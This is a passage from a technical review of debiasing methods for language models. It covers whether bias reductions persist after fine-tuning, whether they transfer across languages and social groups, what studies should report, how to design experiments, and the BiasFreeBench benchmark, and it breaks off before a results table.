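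Adding biographies as a third dataset made training unstable. One combination of methods reached a WinoBias gap of 4.93, by far the best result, but only one of its six runs produced a usable model. The more stable combination reached 8.67, slightly worse than fine-tuning RoBERTa directly. On DWMW, the model accepted 81.1% of the dialect tweets with debiasing and 80.7% without it, so nearly all the gain there came from the extra data.

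### General debiasing followed by fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues debiased the model on a task similar to the one it was later fine-tuned on. Most methods in the literature, such as CDA on Wikipedia, don't target a particular task, and studies of whether their effects last after fine-tuning have had less encouraging results.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, used a corpus of news commentary to debias seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families for gender. They applied CDA, dropout and context-debias, which trains a model to keep its vectors for words like "nurse" at right angles to those for gendered words. All three methods lowered bias on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and a third test of the same kind.

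They then fine-tuned the models on three tasks. Measured bias fell on sentence similarity, but the debiased models tended to be more biased than the originals on predicting jobs from biographies and on natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Across the 28 original and debiased models, the rank correlation between the general bias tests and the bias on tasks ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, and only two of the nine values were statistically significant. When they retested the models on the general tests after fine-tuning, only one value was significant.

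Kaneko and colleagues contrast this with the findings of Jin and colleagues, whose gender results come from one model and two datasets. The two papers disagree less than this contrast suggests, because the benefit Jin and colleagues found was weakest for gender.

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ordinary and debiased versions of BERT-large on two tasks, predicting occupations from biographies and detecting toxic comments. They fine-tuned each version on the original task data and, separately, on that data plus copies with gendered words and names swapped. The table shows the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly classifies a positive example.

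| BERT-large | Biographies, original | Biographies, swapped | Comments, original | Comments, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not debiased | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| CDA | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

On the original task data, debiasing the model first made almost no difference for biographies and increased the gap for comments. Changing the task data helped more. But the paper's error margins for biographies are 0.02 to 0.03, so even the best combination for biographies, CDA followed by swapped data, is not clearly better than the untreated model.

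SentenceDebias did much better on another measure. When Tokpo and colleagues swapped the gendered words in a biography, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.051 with the ordinary model and 0.007 with SentenceDebias. The method edits the sentence vector that goes into the classifier, so "he" and "she" have little direct effect on the classifier. The classifier can still use other clues to gender, which would explain why the gap between men and women stayed at 0.132. Whether the reduction carried over therefore depends on which kind of fairness is needed.

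In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) debiased BERT with CDA and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the sentences contained a word for women. They ran this experiment on three datasets, two for natural language inference and one for toxic comments. In a second experiment, they used between 100 and 10,000 examples with no words for women.

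Fine-tuning usually made the debiased model more biased on StereoSet, but its score peaked at around 55. The score stayed close to its starting value with few examples and rose as the dataset grew. The share of sentences about women had no consistent effect across the three datasets. It is also a rough measure of bias, since a dataset could mention a woman in every sentence and describe every one as a nurse.

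Liu and colleagues conclude that a debiased model's score is an approximate lower bound for its score after fine-tuning. In their later experiments with full tasks, a debiased BERT scored 53.20 before fine-tuning and between 54.53 and 54.94 after it. They describe the increase as relearned bias, but the original BERT scored 60.28 in Meade and colleagues' survey. If that figure is a fair baseline here, roughly three quarters of the reduction remained after fine-tuning.

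On the tasks themselves, the debiased models were also less biased than ordinary models after the same fine-tuning, in all six combinations of two models and three tasks. For example, debiased BERT's bias on biographies was 0.013, compared with 0.018 for ordinary BERT. But its accuracy also fell sharply, from 72.2% to 66.8%, and the lower accuracy may itself explain the lower bias.

### Why the reduction shrinks

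There are three main explanations for these results, and they lead to different remedies.

One is forgetting. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters to suit the new task, and nothing in the new objective protects the earlier debiasing. If forgetting is the main problem, holding the debiased parameters in place should help. Liu and colleagues tried this with a penalty on changes to the attention heads, the components that relate the words of a text to one another. They penalised only the heads that debiasing had improved:

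$$\gamma \sum_{h} a_h \,\lVert \theta_h - \theta_h^{\text{debiased}} \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta_h$ stands for the parameters of head $h$, and $a_h$ gives more weight to heads that matter for the task. The rise in BERT's StereoSet score shrank from 1.33 to 0.35 points on sentence similarity and from 1.74 to 0.76 on inference, but only from 1.58 to 1.47 on biographies.

Cruder ways of preventing changes to the model during fine-tuning have mixed results. When Jin and colleagues froze the encoder, bias fell on Gab but rose on Stormfront and DWMW, perhaps because a classifier that can't adjust its encoder relies on simple cues such as group names. Penalising changes to all parameters equally didn't help. Jin and colleagues suggest that their own reductions lasted because upstream training had left the model relying little on group names, and the small parameter changes in early fine-tuning hardly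 affected that reliance.

A second explanation is that the new data restores the bias. According to Kaneko and colleagues, the texts themselves may be biased, or the labels may add bias to harmless texts, as when "A nurse is walking" is labelled as implying "A woman is walking". They point out that, across the three tasks, the number of models that became more biased rises with the imbalance between male and female words. But it also rises with dataset size, which ranges from 5,700 to 393,000 examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of biased data from that of longer training.

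Bias on the tasks also rises during fine-tuning in both debiased and ordinary models, so the rise alone isn't evidence that debiased models are relearning bias. A new classifier that can't yet recognise surgeons can't recognise male surgeons more often than female ones, so this gap can appear only as it learns the task.

The comparison by Tokpo and colleagues suggests that biased task data are not the whole problem. If they were, a debiased model should keep its advantage when the task data are balanced. With swapped data, however, the CDA version of BERT-large beat the untreated model by only 0.006 on biographies and 0.001 on comments.

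That result better fits a third explanation, that the first bias test measured something other than what drives bias on the task. If so, there may have been little useful reduction to lose. Tokpo and colleagues found that context-debias lowered BERT-large's SEAT effect size from 1.68 to 0.26 but raised its log probability bias score from 1.30 to 1.65. SentenceDebias left the SEAT score unchanged but lowered the log probability score to 0.51. They also trained a classifier to detect gender in the model's vectors for gendered words, then ran it on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". It predicted the stereotypical gender 78% of the time before SentenceDebias and 76% after, although its confidence dropped sharply. A classifier trained for a new task could use the same remaining gender information.

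Prompting can help test this explanation because it gives the model instructions or examples without changing its parameters. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* compares fine-tuning and prompting on eight small models. The correlation between general bias tests and bias on tasks was between −0.02 and 0.25 with fine-tuning, and between 0.29 and 0.44 with prompting. With eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so none of these values is convincing alone.

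*Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports much stronger correlations between a model's bias before and after prompting, at least 0.94 for gender in working out what pronouns refer to and at least 0.69 for religion in question answering. In *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), the correlation stayed strong even when the prompt told the model to be fair or to be biased. It therefore seems that at least some general bias measures are linked to behaviour on tasks, and that fine-tuning weakens this link.

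The three explanations can all be true. When a general debiasing method is followed by long fine-tuning, the mismatch between tests probably explains much of the problem, since neither balancing the task data nor freezing parameters reliably restores the benefit.

### Further training of newer models

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) reports a more positive result for Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Their method trains a model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. It lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, raises that of the other, and penalises the squared difference between the two. Another penalty limits changes to the model's output on neutral prompts.

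Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to make predictions from three datasets about credit, employment and income, either by feeding the models' vectors to a separate classifier or by fine-tuning the models. In most settings, the debiased models made fairer predictions without a significant loss of accuracy. The researchers chose among saved versions of each model by accuracy alone, so they didn't select versions for fairness. Also applying CDA to the task data improved fairness further.

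The debiasing questions and the later decisions both concern money and work. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the debiasing is similarly matched to the later task. This match may be why both studies found a lasting benefit while work on general debiasing mostly did not, although no experiment here varies the match while keeping the method fixed.

Yahia and colleagues studied how bias develops in models without debiasing. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model from 2025, stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training. They then stayed fairly stable, even while the model was trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. Their results show that ordinary later training leaves these scores mostly unchanged, but not that a targeted method would fail at that stage. The gains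 Arzaghi and colleagues obtained on finished models also suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

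## Whether a reduction extends to other languages and to groups not on the list

A multilingual model uses one set of parameters for many languages. If it represents gender similarly in all of them, debiasing it with English text could also reduce its bias in Thai. Likewise, if a model's gender bias and religious bias have a common source, debiasing with a list of gender words might reduce both.

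### Why a translated list is a new list

A developer who doesn't want to rely on carry-over from English needs an attribute list for each language. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues made such lists for French, German and Dutch in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). They translated the English words where the translation kept the same relation, then asked a native speaker to add words with no English equivalent.

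The French and German lists cover different text from the English list. French has no counterpart to his/her because its possessives agree with the thing owned, so "sa mère" means both "his mother" and "her mother". The French list therefore lacks one of the most common English pairs. The German list has ihm/ihr ("him" and "her" as indirect objects) but not "sein" ("his"). A program that mechanically swaps the listed words leaves "sein Vater" (his father) unchanged and turns "ihr Vater" (her father) into "ihm Vater", which is ungrammatical.

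Grammatical gender also changes which words count as attribute words. "Teacher", "doctor" and "nurse" are target words in English, but German has male and female forms of each, and the German list includes all three pairs. The list changes only the noun, but the article must change too when "der Lehrer" (the male teacher) becomes "die Lehrerin" (the female teacher). Lan and colleagues cite the same problem with French articles and adjectives as a reason to avoid fixed lists.

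Some differences between the word lists are accidental. The French list still contains the English words "brother" and "sister", and all three new lists include "grandmother", which the English list lacks. If debiasing works better in German than in English, the difference in word lists may be the reason.

### Debiasing in one language and testing in another

Reusens and colleagues used mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They debiased it separately in English, French, German and Dutch, each time using Wikipedia text in that language, and tested every version in all four. They used CDA, dropout, SentenceDebias, INLP and, for gender only, DensRay, which is another projection method.

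The test used translations of three random samples of CrowS-Pairs items, apparently 40 for each kind of bias. The figures below are distances from the ideal stereotype score of 50, averaged over gender, race and religion.

| Method | Tested in | Before | Debiased in English | In French | In German | In Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceDebias | English | 6.11 | 7.78 | 6.94 | 6.94 | 6.94 |
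| | French | 11.11 | 10.00 | 12.22 | 7.50 | 10.28 |
| | German | 9.33 | 6.57 | 6.29 | 4.89 | 6.83 |
| | Dutch | 17.66 | 15.14 | 14.86 | 14.59 | 15.71 |
| CDA | English | 6.11 | 13.43 | 9.44 | 10.19 | 7.69 |
| | French | 11.11 | 12.60 | 10.00 | 8.43 | 9.07 |
| | German | 9.33 | 10.75 | 9.45 | 6.38 | 6.04 |
| | Dutch | 17.66 | 16.84 | 15.05 | 17.10 | 14.69 |

SentenceDebias transferred fairly well to German and Dutch, whichever language was used for debiasing. Oddly, English, French and Dutch each got their worst SentenceDebias result when debiasing was done in that same language. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The French gender score, for example, fell from 50.83 to 46.67 after debiasing in French. That is a change of about five items in 120, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

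CDA worked best with Dutch text and worst with English. The word lists probably aren't the main reason, because the four languages rank in the same order with dropout, which uses no list. Reusens and colleagues suggest that extra training helps most in the language mBERT is weakest in, which is Dutch. That doesn't explain as well why Dutch text also gave the best German scores.

#### Percentages of a small baseline

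Every method made the English score worse, whatever the debiasing language. But there was little to improve, because the English score started 6.11 points from 50. A model that picked between the two versions at random would land about 6.3 points from 50, on average, in a sample of 40 items.

A small baseline also makes percentage changes look larger. English CDA raised the English distance by 7.3 points, mostly through religion, for which the list has only six triples. That is a 120% increase over the English baseline of 6.11. The largest CDA reduction in Dutch was three points, or 17% of the Dutch baseline.

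The overall result depends on the averaging method. Reusens and colleagues report an average reduction of 13% for SentenceDebias and almost no change for CDA, which matches dividing the average change by the average baseline. Averaging the 16 separate percentages instead gives a 10% reduction for SentenceDebias and a 9% increase for CDA. Without the English tests, CDA shows a reduction of about 11% with either method.

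### From English to Thai and Indonesian

In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) tested whether bias reduction carries over to less similar languages. They debiased XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages, with text from 514,084 English Wikipedia articles. They then measured its bias on 1,042 CrowS-Pairs items translated with Google Translate.

Their bias score (NBS) is the average absolute gap between the model's scores for the two versions of a sentence, divided by the typical size of the model's scores. They report the relative reduction

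$$\text{Reduction} = \frac{\text{NBS} - \text{NBS}'}{\text{NBS}} \times 100\%,$$

where NBS′ is the score after debiasing. (Their results table prints reductions with a minus sign, the reverse of this formula. The table below uses positive numbers.)

| Test language | NBS before | CDA | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.06 | 12.69% | 9.55% | 22.42% |
| Chinese | 50.79 | 5.29% | 2.67% | 37.96% |
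| Russian | 38.30 | 6.30% | 4.96% | 23.86% |
| Thai | 63.41 | 3.86% | 4.61% | 34.33% |
| Indonesian | 50.40 | 5.06% | 5.13% | 22.93% |

None of these baselines is close to zero, so the percentages are easier to trust than those for mBERT in English. All three methods reduced the score in every language. But CDA's word swaps seem to have contributed little outside English, since dropout, which swaps no words, did about as well as CDA in Indonesian and slightly better in Thai.

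SentenceDebias did better in Chinese and Thai than in English. Zhou and Lu think the languages share a bias subspace, so directions estimated from English text also carry group information in the other languages. That is plausible, but their score doesn't measure which version the model favors, and it would be zero for a model that didn't respond to the changed words. Removing part of the final vectors could lower the score by weakening the model's response to words in general, and Zhou and Lu report no test of language ability after debiasing.

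Zhou and Lu warn that low scores in other models can reflect poor comprehension rather than fairness. They give this explanation for Qwen 2.5, which scores 26.40 in Chinese but only 12.96 in Thai, a language they say it does not properly support.

Translated items can also miss local stereotypes. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found no notable difference in bias between monolingual and multilingual models on items translated from English. But on items from a survey of the German community, German BERT was much more biased than multilingual BERT.

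### Newer multilingual models

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and two Aya models on only English data. Training on Panda, a set of 95,000 sentences designed to counter bias, lowered bias in other languages in nearly all cases. But the models became worse at answering general questions in those languages, and more often continued a text in the wrong language. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend debiasing a model in the language in which it will be used.

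Two other results suggest that how well a reduction carries over to other languages depends on the method. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work that applied debiasing directly to a model's vectors had limited effect across languages. Debiasing carried over better when the researchers first mapped the vectors of Aya Expanse into a space where translated sentences lie close together. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) found that multilingual debiasing reduced racial and religious bias more than monolingual debiasing did. Nearly all its methods worked less well for race in Japanese; the exception was Self-Debias, which needs no word list.

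Neplenbroek and colleagues also looked at kinds of bias that the training data didn't cover. In English, training on Panda reduced Llama 3.1's bias only for age and gender, both of which Panda covers. In the other languages, most other biases fell too. Llama also lost ability in those languages, so some of this broader reduction may come from that loss.

### Debiasing for one group and testing on others

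In "No Free Lunch", Chand and colleagues measured such side effects in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four methods to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, and then scored all four kinds of bias on StereoSet's follow-up sentences. Two of the methods subtract a bias direction from the model's vectors, either at one late layer (logit steering) or at the last five layers (activation patching). The other two are a written instruction to avoid bias and BiasEdit, which the researchers trained on StereoSet items.

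This produced 160 debiased versions. The icat score, which combines the stereotype and language modelling scores, improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of them. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests on untargeted biases. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because one counts improvements and the other declines.

The targeted stereotype score fell in only 78 of the 160 versions, so the damage was not just a side effect of successful debiasing. The score fell in 29 of 40 versions with BiasEdit, but in 14 of 40 with logit steering. When profession was the target, the profession icat score fell by 3.16 points on average. When race was the target, the race icat score fell by 1.70 and the profession icat score by 3.20.

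#### Separating bias from fluency

A lower icat score doesn't necessarily mean more bias. In this invented example, three different changes cost the same four points:

| Change | Language modelling score | Stereotype score | icat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 90 | 60 | 72 |
| Less fluent, equally biased | 85 | 60 | 68 |
| More biased, equally fluent | 90 | 62.2 | 68 |
| Overcorrected, equally fluent | 90 | 37.8 | 68 |

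Chand and colleagues also report the two components. Averaged over methods and targets, the language modelling score fell in seven of the ten models, with larger drops in smaller models. They name three models in which the average stereotype score rose: Gemma 2B, DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 3B. So lost fluency seems to have been the more widespread problem, but in their plot of stereotype scores alone, many versions improved on the target and got worse elsewhere.

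The largest side effects in both directions appeared in religion, followed by gender. These categories also had the fewest test items, with 78 for religion and 242 for gender, compared with 827 for profession and 976 for race. One changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points and the race score by 0.1, so chance alone would tend to put the largest swings in religion. Chand and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they also suggest that religion is closely entangled with other topics in the models.

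The study also has no control intervention, such as removing a random direction. Without one, it's unclear whether religion scores changed because gender and religion are linked in the model or because almost any edit would have changed them.

### When reducing one bias lowers another

Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, found more helpful side effects. They trained toxic-comment classifiers with a constraint that kept each group's error rates close to the overall rates. The bias measure is the sum of the remaining gaps, so zero is ideal.

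| Classifier | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not debiased | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 |
| Debiased for gender | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 |
| Debiased for race | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 |
| Debiased for religion | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 |

Debiasing for gender reduced religious bias almost as much as debiasing for religion did, but debiasing for religion slightly increased gender and race bias. All three debiased classifiers were more accurate than the original, so higher accuracy can't explain why only two of them reduced bias in categories they didn't target.

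In static word vectors, removing gender directions barely changed the racial and religious bias scores. Cheng and colleagues expected this because the word lists for the three kinds of bias don't overlap. But the order of debiasing mattered. Removing race directions raised the average distance between racial terms and stereotypes from 0.892 to 0.925, but removing them after gender directions left it at 0.892. Removing both sets at once raised it to 0.924.

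Lan and colleagues debiased three English and two French models for gender and race, then tested them on seven other CrowS-Pairs categories. Of the 35 scores, 26 moved closer to 50, including the religion scores of all five models. But BERT's age score rose from 55.23 to 63.22, and the disability score of CamemBERT, a French model, rose from 62.12 to 77.27.

Even within one category, a method may miss some groups. *GRADIEND* (2025) learns a separate change to the model for each pair of groups, and its Black/White version doesn't target bias about Asian people. A method can also fail when applied to a new category. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), one way of selecting model features reduced gender and race bias but increased education bias by 75.5%.

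### How one method can have opposite side effects

For projection methods, simple geometry allows both outcomes. Let $g$ be a gender direction and $r$ a direction for religious bias, both of length 1, and let $c = \langle g, r \rangle$ measure how closely they align. If a method removes $g$ from a vector $h$, the component along $r$ becomes

$$\langle h, r \rangle - c\,\langle h, g \rangle.$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $h$ has a religious component of 0.4. Removing gender lowers the religious component to 0.1 if the gender component is 0.6, but raises it to 0.7 if the gender component is −0.6. If the directions are at right angles, or the word has no gender component, the religious component doesn't change. The side effect can therefore differ between words in the same model, and a test's average depends on which words it contains.

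The effect on other groups needs a different explanation when a method retrains the model. A toxicity classifier may treat any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, and some comments mention both gender and race. Correcting its response to gender words could then also weaken its response to mentions of other groups. This would explain why debiasing for gender also reduced bias for race and religion, but not why debiasing for religion didn't reduce the other biases.

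The measures also differ. Cheng and colleagues compared error rates in classifiers that became more accurate, while icat lowers a model's score for any loss of fluency. A method could reduce several stereotypes at once and still score poorly on icat if it reduced the model's fluency enough.

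## What a debiasing study should report

Readers need to know the attribute-word list, the debiasing corpus, the training choices and the test to interpret a reported bias reduction. Many papers leave some of these out.

Antoniak and Mimno ask researchers to trace the origin of each word list, check features such as word frequency, and publish the list in full. For several papers, they couldn't tell which list belonged to which experiment. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* recommends comparing the original model with two fine-tuned copies, one trained on the original data and one on the debiased data. It also recommends checking whether the reduction in bias justifies any loss of performance.

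Two other recommendations address chance variation in results. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring uncertainty over both training seeds and test items. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) recommends randomising as many training choices as possible, including the hyperparameter search.

The reporting sheet below combines these recommendations with items inferred from the experiments described in earlier sections.

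| What to report | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full attribute list, its origin and all edits | Assuming that the method covers words it never received | Published |
| Frequency of each listed word in the debiasing corpus | Counting a pair as covered when it never occurs | Published for bias tests, inferred for debiasing |
| Corpus name, version, sample and filtering | Repeating the study on different text without knowing it | Inferred |
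| Length of the training examples | Crediting the source of a text with an effect of its length | Inferred |
| Swap rules, including names and words with two counterparts | Blaming the method for faulty or missing swaps | Inferred |
| A control trained on the same text without swaps | Crediting debiasing with the effect of extra training | Published |
| Words, formats and items shared with the bias test | Mistaking a fit to the test for a general reduction | Inferred |
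| Number of settings tried, and the score used to choose among them | Reporting the luckiest of many attempts | Inferred |
| Score for each seed, and intervals that compare models on the same items | Mistaking chance for an effect | Published |
| Language ability | Counting damage to the model as lower bias | Published |
| Scores for groups and biases that the method didn't target | Overlooking harm to other groups | Inferred |

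The last item rests mainly on the results of Chand and colleagues, who often found that reducing one kind of bias made another worse.

A debiasing study should report the error from seeds and the error from test items separately, because either can be larger. On the 262 gender items of CrowS-Pairs, the choice of items matters much more than the seed. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance.

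Language ability can also vary between seeds. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) lists its five seeds and averages language-task scores over the five debiased models. This is better than testing one model, but the table gives only the averages, so readers could miss a large loss in one of the five.

### The sheet for one published study

Xie and Lukasiewicz document their work better than most. The entries below concern their gender experiments, except where noted.

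| Item | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute list | All 56 pairs and their source | Why the source counts 57 pairs |
| Word frequencies | Nothing | Everything |
| Corpus | English Wikipedia, with a random 20% of the augmented text | The date of the Wikipedia copy |
| Example length | Single sentences of about 107 tokens on average | How they split the text |
| Swap rules | An algorithm for exchanging groups | A rule for words with two counterparts |
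| Control without swaps | Nothing | Everything |
| Overlap with the tests | Nothing | Everything |
| Choice of settings | Learning rate chosen by loss on held-out text | How they chose the number of trainable parameters for race and religion |
| Seeds and intervals | Mean and standard deviation of five runs, but one run for the corpus comparison | Scores of individual runs, and intervals over test items |
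| Language ability | Perplexity, language modelling score, fact retrieval and a pronoun task | Whether the perplexity text was also in the debiasing corpus |
| Untargeted biases | Nothing | Race and religion scores of the models debiased for gender |

The code is public and may fill some of these gaps. The most serious gap is the missing control, because without it readers can't tell how much of the change came from extra training on Wikipedia.

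The example length also looks odd. Liang and colleagues found that Wikipedia sentences average 24 words, so "sentences" of 107 tokens may be paragraphs. If so, the comparison with 1,024-token blocks used paragraphs rather than sentences.

Xie and Lukasiewicz chose the learning rate without looking at a bias score, which avoids picking a rate that scored well by chance. For race and religion, however, they found their usual number of trainable parameters "no longer sufficient for successful debiasing" and tried larger numbers. They don't explain how they judged success. If they used CrowS-Pairs or StereoSet, the final scores on those tests partly reflect the search.

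Their tests of language ability go further than most and show a decline that the language modelling score does not reflect. After adapter tuning, BERT's language modelling score rose slightly, from 84.17 to 84.97, but on one set of factual questions, the share with the right answer among BERT's top ten fell from 28.69% to 21.97%.

### One shared setup or several

Testing debiasing methods with the same corpus and word lists, as in Meade and colleagues' survey, makes them comparable, because a difference between two scores can't come from different data. It doesn't show whether the better method would still score better with other data.

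Xie and Lukasiewicz's corpus comparison shows that the choice of corpus can change the ranking of their four training methods. With single Wikipedia sentences, adapter tuning had the best CrowS-Pairs score and full fine-tuning the worst. With 1,024-token blocks of Wikipedia, full fine-tuning had the best score and adapter tuning the worst. A study that used only one of these corpora on this benchmark would have recommended the method that ranked worst with the other. The ranking changed less on StereoSet, where adapter tuning fell from first to second.

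If every research group picks its own corpora and attribute-word lists, nobody can compare their methods, and each group can choose data that favor its own method. A reasonable compromise is to run every method on a shared default corpus and list, then repeat the comparison with at least one other corpus and list, selected before anyone sees the results.

### A design with two corpora, two lists and three seeds

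Suppose a researcher wants to know whether CDA's effect on GPT-2 depends on the data. Two corpora, two attribute lists and three seeds make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 debiased models. Three controls for each corpus, trained on the same text without swaps, bring the total to 18 training runs. (CDA usually drops text without a listed word, so the two lists would normally select different text. The researcher should select the text once and use it with both lists. Otherwise each list needs its own controls.)

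Here are invented reductions in the stereotype score, each averaged over three seeds:

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia | 5 | 6 |
| Forum | 3 | 0 |

The average reduction is 5.5 points with the encyclopaedia and 1.5 with the forum, so the corpus effect is 4 points. The average is 4 points with the short list and 3 with the long one, so the list effect is only 1 point. But switching from the short list to the long one increases the reduction by 1 point with the encyclopaedia and decreases it by 3 with the forum. The 4-point difference between these changes is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the list depends on the corpus. An experiment that varied only one input at a time could miss it.

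Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between seeds. The corpus effect compares two averages of six runs, and the interaction combines four averages of three runs, so their standard errors are

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 0.58\,\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\sqrt{4\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 1.15\,\sigma.$$

With 12 runs, an effect must be about 3.2 times its standard error for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. For adapter tuning on GPT-2, $\sigma$ was 1.13 points on CrowS-Pairs, so the experiment could detect a corpus or list effect of about 2.1 points, or an interaction of about 4.2 points, with that probability. In the invented example, it would very probably detect the corpus effect, probably miss the list effect, and have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

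The corpus effect includes any change caused by extra training on each corpus. To isolate the effect on debiasing, the researcher has to subtract the control results, which adds noise and raises the smallest detectable corpus effect to about 3.4 points.

These figures apply only to the 262 sentences in the test. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, also accounts for the choice of test items. It randomly samples both seeds and test items with replacement, then recalculates the difference between the models. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. The method tests both models on the same sampled items, and if each debiased model has a counterpart that started from the same pre-trained model, it samples the two as a pair.

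Resampling only three seeds understates the variance between seeds by a third on average, but the choice of test items would usually add more uncertainty than the seeds anyway. If a change of corpus consistently changes 45 of the 262 answers, the choice of items adds a standard error of about 2.6 points. This raises the smallest corpus effect that the design could reliably detect from 2.1 to more than 7 points.

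To check a ranking, the researcher would run two methods through the same design, which takes 24 debiased models. If both methods vary equally between seeds, the design could detect whether the gap between them changes by about 2.8 points from one corpus to the other, again on these 262 sentences. The gap between adapter tuning and full fine-tuning changed by about 9 points between Wikipedia sentences and blocks. The design can't show how the methods would do on a third corpus, so the two corpora should differ as much as the texts on which people will use the method.

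### The cost of more runs

So many runs are practical for small models, despite the usual objection that they require too much computing. Xie and Lukasiewicz needed about five hours on one graphics card to debias GPT-2 with adapter tuning, so 18 runs would take about 90 hours, or just under four days. SentenceDebias needs no training.

The objection is much stronger for methods that change pre-training. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT and estimate that each run used 1,728 chip-hours on Google's TPUs. Twelve such runs would need more than 20,000 chip-hours. Using a smaller model instead, such as Trhlik and colleagues' BabyLM model, would make the full design practical.

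Bouthillier and colleagues show how to learn more from the same number of runs. They repeated training on five tasks, two of them with BERT, and varied one source of randomness at a time. Resampling the data changed the results most. Varying the initial parameter values, as many researchers do by changing the seed, usually caused less than half as much variance.

This matters because repeated runs can't average out a choice that they all share. If a share $\rho$ of a single run's variance comes from such a choice, the average of $k$ runs still has a variance of

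$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If half the variance comes from the particular 20% sample of Wikipedia, averaging 12 runs on one sample leaves 54% of the variance, while drawing a fresh sample for each run leaves only 8% and takes almost no extra computing. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that randomising more choices brought a less intensive procedure closer to the ideal one, which repeats the whole search for settings in every run and needs 51 times as much computing.

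A researcher who can do only four runs should usually do one for each combination of two corpora and two word lists. Running four seeds on a single combination would give a better estimate of noise, but it would not show how the corpus or list affects the result. With one run per combination, the researcher has to take the estimate of noise from an earlier study.

### BiasFreeBench

For chat models, the closest thing to a shared setup is a benchmark that appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared eight debiasing methods on seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. (Two of them had also worked on BiasEdit.) Four of the methods change only the prompt:

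- Self-Awareness adds a warning about bias to the question.
- Self-Reflection asks the model to check its first answer for bias and answer again.
- Self-Help has the model rewrite the question to remove bias, then answer the new version in a fresh session.
- Chain-of-thought (CoT) asks the model to reason step by step about how to avoid bias.

The other four change the model's parameters:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on anti-stereotypical replies.
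- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer an anti-stereotypical reply to a stereotypical one.
- Task Vector first trains a deliberately biased copy, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model.
- Safe RLHF rewards helpful replies and penalises harmful ones.

#### Questions and scoring

The benchmark scores written answers instead of probabilities or vectors. Its first test uses 15,678 questions from BBQ that don't give enough information to answer. In one, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model has to say which of them is productive. The second test, FairMT-Bench, has 10,195 five-turn conversations and scores only the last reply.

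Language models sort the BBQ answers into stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and "unknown", which includes refusals and answers such as "both". The Bias-Free Score is the share of answers that are not stereotypical:

$$\text{BFS} = \frac{N_{\text{anti}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}{N_{\text{stereo}} + N_{\text{anti}} + N_{\text{unknown}}}.$$

On FairMT-Bench, the score is the share of replies that the automatic judges don't consider biased. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic judgments on all the BBQ answers they checked and on 94% of the FairMT-Bench replies.

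The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below. The third column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many of the answers other than "unknown" are stereotypical.

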